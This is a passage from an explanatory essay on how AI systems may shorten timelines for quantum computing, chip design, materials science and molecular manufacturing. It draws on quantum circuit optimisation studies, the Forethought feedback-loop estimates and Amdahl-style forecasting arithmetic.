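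In October, Andi Gu and colleagues at Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra applied the method to eight circuits. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) explains that they gave the company's Claude model a plain-language specification of each circuit. An automatic evaluator then scored every design by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of gates, so a lower score was better. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that the score fell by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine, the smallest improvement, and by a factor of more than 9,100 for the largest.

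The largest reduction was for a decoder in a proposed quantum optimisation algorithm. Its qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, a factor of 79, so the number of gates must have fallen by a factor of about 115. A gain that large suggests nobody had tried very hard to optimise the earlier design.

Elliptic-curve point addition, the central step in breaking that kind of encryption, is a harder test because several groups had already worked on it. The Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ, in *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán*, gives figures for one of Claude's designs and two earlier ones. The last column is the product of each design's figures.

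| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.5 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 × 10⁹ |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 × 10⁹ |

Claude's design needs 17 times fewer gates than the one by Luo and colleagues, but Schrottenloher's has a lower combined qubit and gate requirement than either. Claude also produced other designs with different trade-offs. The 935-qubit design is still valuable, because early machines will have few logical qubits.

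The improvement came from a new way to undo intermediate results. A quantum computer has to undo them because erasing them would disturb the superposition. Earlier designs recorded every choice made during the calculation so that they could reverse it. After 53 hours, with a few general prompts from the researchers, Claude found a formula that recovers each choice from the numbers that remain. Claude proved the key statements in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

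These are estimates for machines that don't exist yet, and some designs accept occasional failures. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* reports that another decoder reserves 19 temporary qubits instead of 665, and about one run in 10,000 needs more than 19. Anthropic also sells Claude, but other groups have had similar success. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) applied AI agents to three quantum simulation problems at the software company Phasecraft. Before the search began, they tested their checking program on deliberately broken solutions.

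### What is a better circuit worth in years?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to redesign the main calculation in an attack on RSA-2048. Gidney's design from 2025 looks up a table separately for each of about 20,000 small prime numbers. The new design shares each lookup among as many as 24 primes. The combined cost of the best version of each is

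- Gidney: 1,691 qubits × 4.71 billion Toffoli gates ≈ 8.0 × 10¹²
- Li and colleagues: 2,433 qubits × 0.978 billion Toffoli gates ≈ 2.4 × 10¹²

The resources required fall by a factor of 3.3. The capacity of quantum computers would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to break RSA-2048 in ten years, so this reduction equals roughly one year of growth.

People had long been making such savings without language models. Anthropic notes that estimates for simulating the iron–sulphur cluster in nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to make ammonia, fell from about 50 trillion Toffoli gates in 2017 to about 340 million in 2025, an average improvement of about 4.4-fold a year. Li and colleagues published their 3.3-fold gain 18 months after Gidney, which is slower than that trend. A forecast that extends the past trend in algorithms already includes about this much progress, so adding it again as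 an effect of AI would count it twice.

### Chips, materials and proteins

AI has had smaller measured effects on the design of ordinary chips. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a system now called AlphaChip could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours. Google later said that AlphaChip's layouts for Trillium, one of Google's AI chips, had 6.2% less wiring than its engineers' layouts. If wires use half of a chip's energy, that would save about 3% of the energy, compared with 25–30% for TSMC's step from N2 to A14. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that older methods often did better in their own tests. Google replied that the researchers had not trained AlphaChip properly before testing it.

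In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a planned Google chip. It also made one part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. Google could use the faster software straight away, but it couldn't use the improved circuit until the next chip was made.

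In materials science, the slow step is finding out whether a predicted material exists and is useful. Google DeepMind's GNoME network predicted 380,000 stable new crystals in 2023. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures it found. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Also in 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A group that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was a new material.

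Protein design has gone further. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's claim that its Mythos 5 model produced strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets without human help, and made parts of the design process ten times as fast. The candidates still need further study. Drexler proposed designed proteins as a first step towards molecular machines in 1981, so this could matter for molecular manufacturing. But proteins work in water and are much softer than the carbon parts of a rod-logic computer, and nobody has shown how to get from proteins to those parts.

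### Three feedback loops

If AI speeds up research on AI and its hardware, the resulting improvements could speed up that research further. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide it into three feedback loops. The last column gives their very rough estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating if AI had fully automated only that loop.

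| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Delay in each round | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

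Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much progress the research buys. Suppose each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the AI's research capacity r times. Each doubling of research then takes

2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, Forethought's central estimate for software, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last and progress accelerates. With r = 0.8, each takes 15% longer and progress slows down. The estimate for software runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so either outcome is possible.

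The hardware loops could continue even if the software loop stalled, because better chips let developers run more AI researchers at the same cost. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Expanding chip production needs even less invention, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, as long as materials last. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% if AI automates both software and chip technology, and at 90% if it also automates production. These estimates exclude limits people might impose, such as regulation.

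A molecular factory that could copy itself would be an extreme case of the production loop, because it would shorten the delay from years to hours. But someone would have to build the first one at the pace of ordinary laboratory work.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that experiments and factories take time, however clever the researchers are. If thinking takes up a share f of a project and AI makes it s times as fast, the project takes

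(1 − f) + f/s

of its original time. A new generation of chips takes TSMC about six years. If half of that work is thinking, doubling the speed of thought saves 18 months, and even instant thought leaves three years.

AI software research has fewer physical delays than hardware research, but AI still speeds it up only modestly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A hardware company using the same models today is unlikely to gain more.

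AI can also speed up some of the physical work. QuEra and Anthropic tested this on a laser of the kind that controls atoms in QuEra's quantum computers. When such a laser loses its exact frequency, the computer stops until someone resets it. Anthropic's AI model Claude experimented with the laser, sometimes unattended overnight, and engineers turned what it learned into an ordinary control program. According to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*, the program fixed the laser in 695 of 700 trials and never falsely reported success. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that most repairs took less than six seconds, while an expert needs five to ten minutes. It also reports that Claude tuned a laser of another wavelength in one night, which usually takes weeks. The test covered only one part of a quantum computer, on a test bench.

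Economists raise a different objection, that new ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or about four doublings of research effort. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density. This ratio agrees with Forethought's figure and would be more than enough for acceleration.

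But past returns probably overstate future ones. Under TSMC's current plans, density would less than double in a decade, even though research budgets have kept growing. The historical data also count laboratories and equipment as research inputs, not just researchers' time. If AI adds only thinking, each doubling of thinking will increase output by less than those data suggest. Forethought accepts both points and still expects output to more than double each time thinking doubles, but it has no direct measurement of this.

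Another objection is that simulations leave things out, which may be why theory did not predict the outcome of CBN's carbon transfers. Even in circuit design, random tests can miss rare faults. Li and colleagues had to calculate the probability of one error, around 10⁻¹⁰, because it was too rare to show up in any practical number of simulated runs. They could do this because the circuit followed known rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the defects in a new machine.

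### Which steps depend on thinking?

AI should help most where progress depends on ideas that a computer can check:

| Step | Main limit | Can a computer check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum algorithms and circuits | Thinking | Often |
| Error-correcting codes and decoders | Thinking, and data from real devices | Mostly, except for rare errors |
| Tuning and repairing quantum computers | Laboratory work that software can partly automate | Yes, from measurements |
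| Building more and better qubits | Fabrication, lasers and cooling | No |
| Designing molecular tools and reactions | Thinking and simulation | Partly |
| Making the tools and testing the reactions | Chemistry and microscope time | No |
| Controlling trillions of tips at once | Engineering and fabrication | No |
| A molecular machine that copies itself | All of the above | No |

Some tests take a fixed amount of time. For example, confirming directly that a logical qubit fails only once in a trillion cycles requires running at least a trillion cycles. That takes 13 days on a superconducting chip like Willow, which has 1.1-microsecond cycles, but about 160 years at 5 milliseconds per cycle, roughly the speed of Helios. Running 100 logical qubits side by side would cut the 160 years to 19 months. Engineers can instead extrapolate from smaller codes, but that could miss rare errors.

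Molecular manufacturing may gain more from AI researchers than chipmaking, where companies already employ tens of thousands of people in research. Very few people work on molecular manufacturing, so AI systems could multiply the number of researchers many times over, and many possible tools and reactions remain unexplored. But the experiments would still be slow.

### How far should the dates move?

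Nobody has measured how much of this research is thinking. If the share is half, the formula gives these dates, counting from the end of 2026:

| Forecast at human speed | Date | Thinking 2 times as fast | Thinking 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new chip generation, six years away | 2032 | 2031 | 2030 |
| A quantum milestone ten years away | 2036 | 2034 | 2032 |
| One rod-logic computer a day, if tool speed doubles every year | 2047 | 2042 | 2038 |

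The share of a project that is thinking matters as much as the speedup. Making thinking ten times as fast would cut a ten-year project to just over eight years if thinking were a fifth of the work, and to just under three years if it were four fifths.

For quantum computers and chips expected in the 2030s, a reasonable estimate is that AI will cut the remaining time by about a quarter. This corresponds to a doubling of research speed, close to what METR estimates for AI software. The cut could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly a half. It should be larger for code-breaking than for most other uses of quantum computers, because code-breaking circuits are easy to check and many people are competing to improve them.

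Forecast dates before 2030 should stay roughly the same. Companies have already designed much of that hardware, and their schedules slip often enough to use up any time AI saves. Some forecasts also already include AI's help. Companies may have counted on it in their plans, as may some of the experts surveyed in 2025, and anyone who extends a recent trend in algorithms includes whatever AI contributed to it.

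The dates for molecular computers are much less certain. AI could cut the wait by half or more if it helps researchers build a machine that copies itself, but it might barely shorten the wait if some chemical step fails in ways that only years of experiments would reveal.
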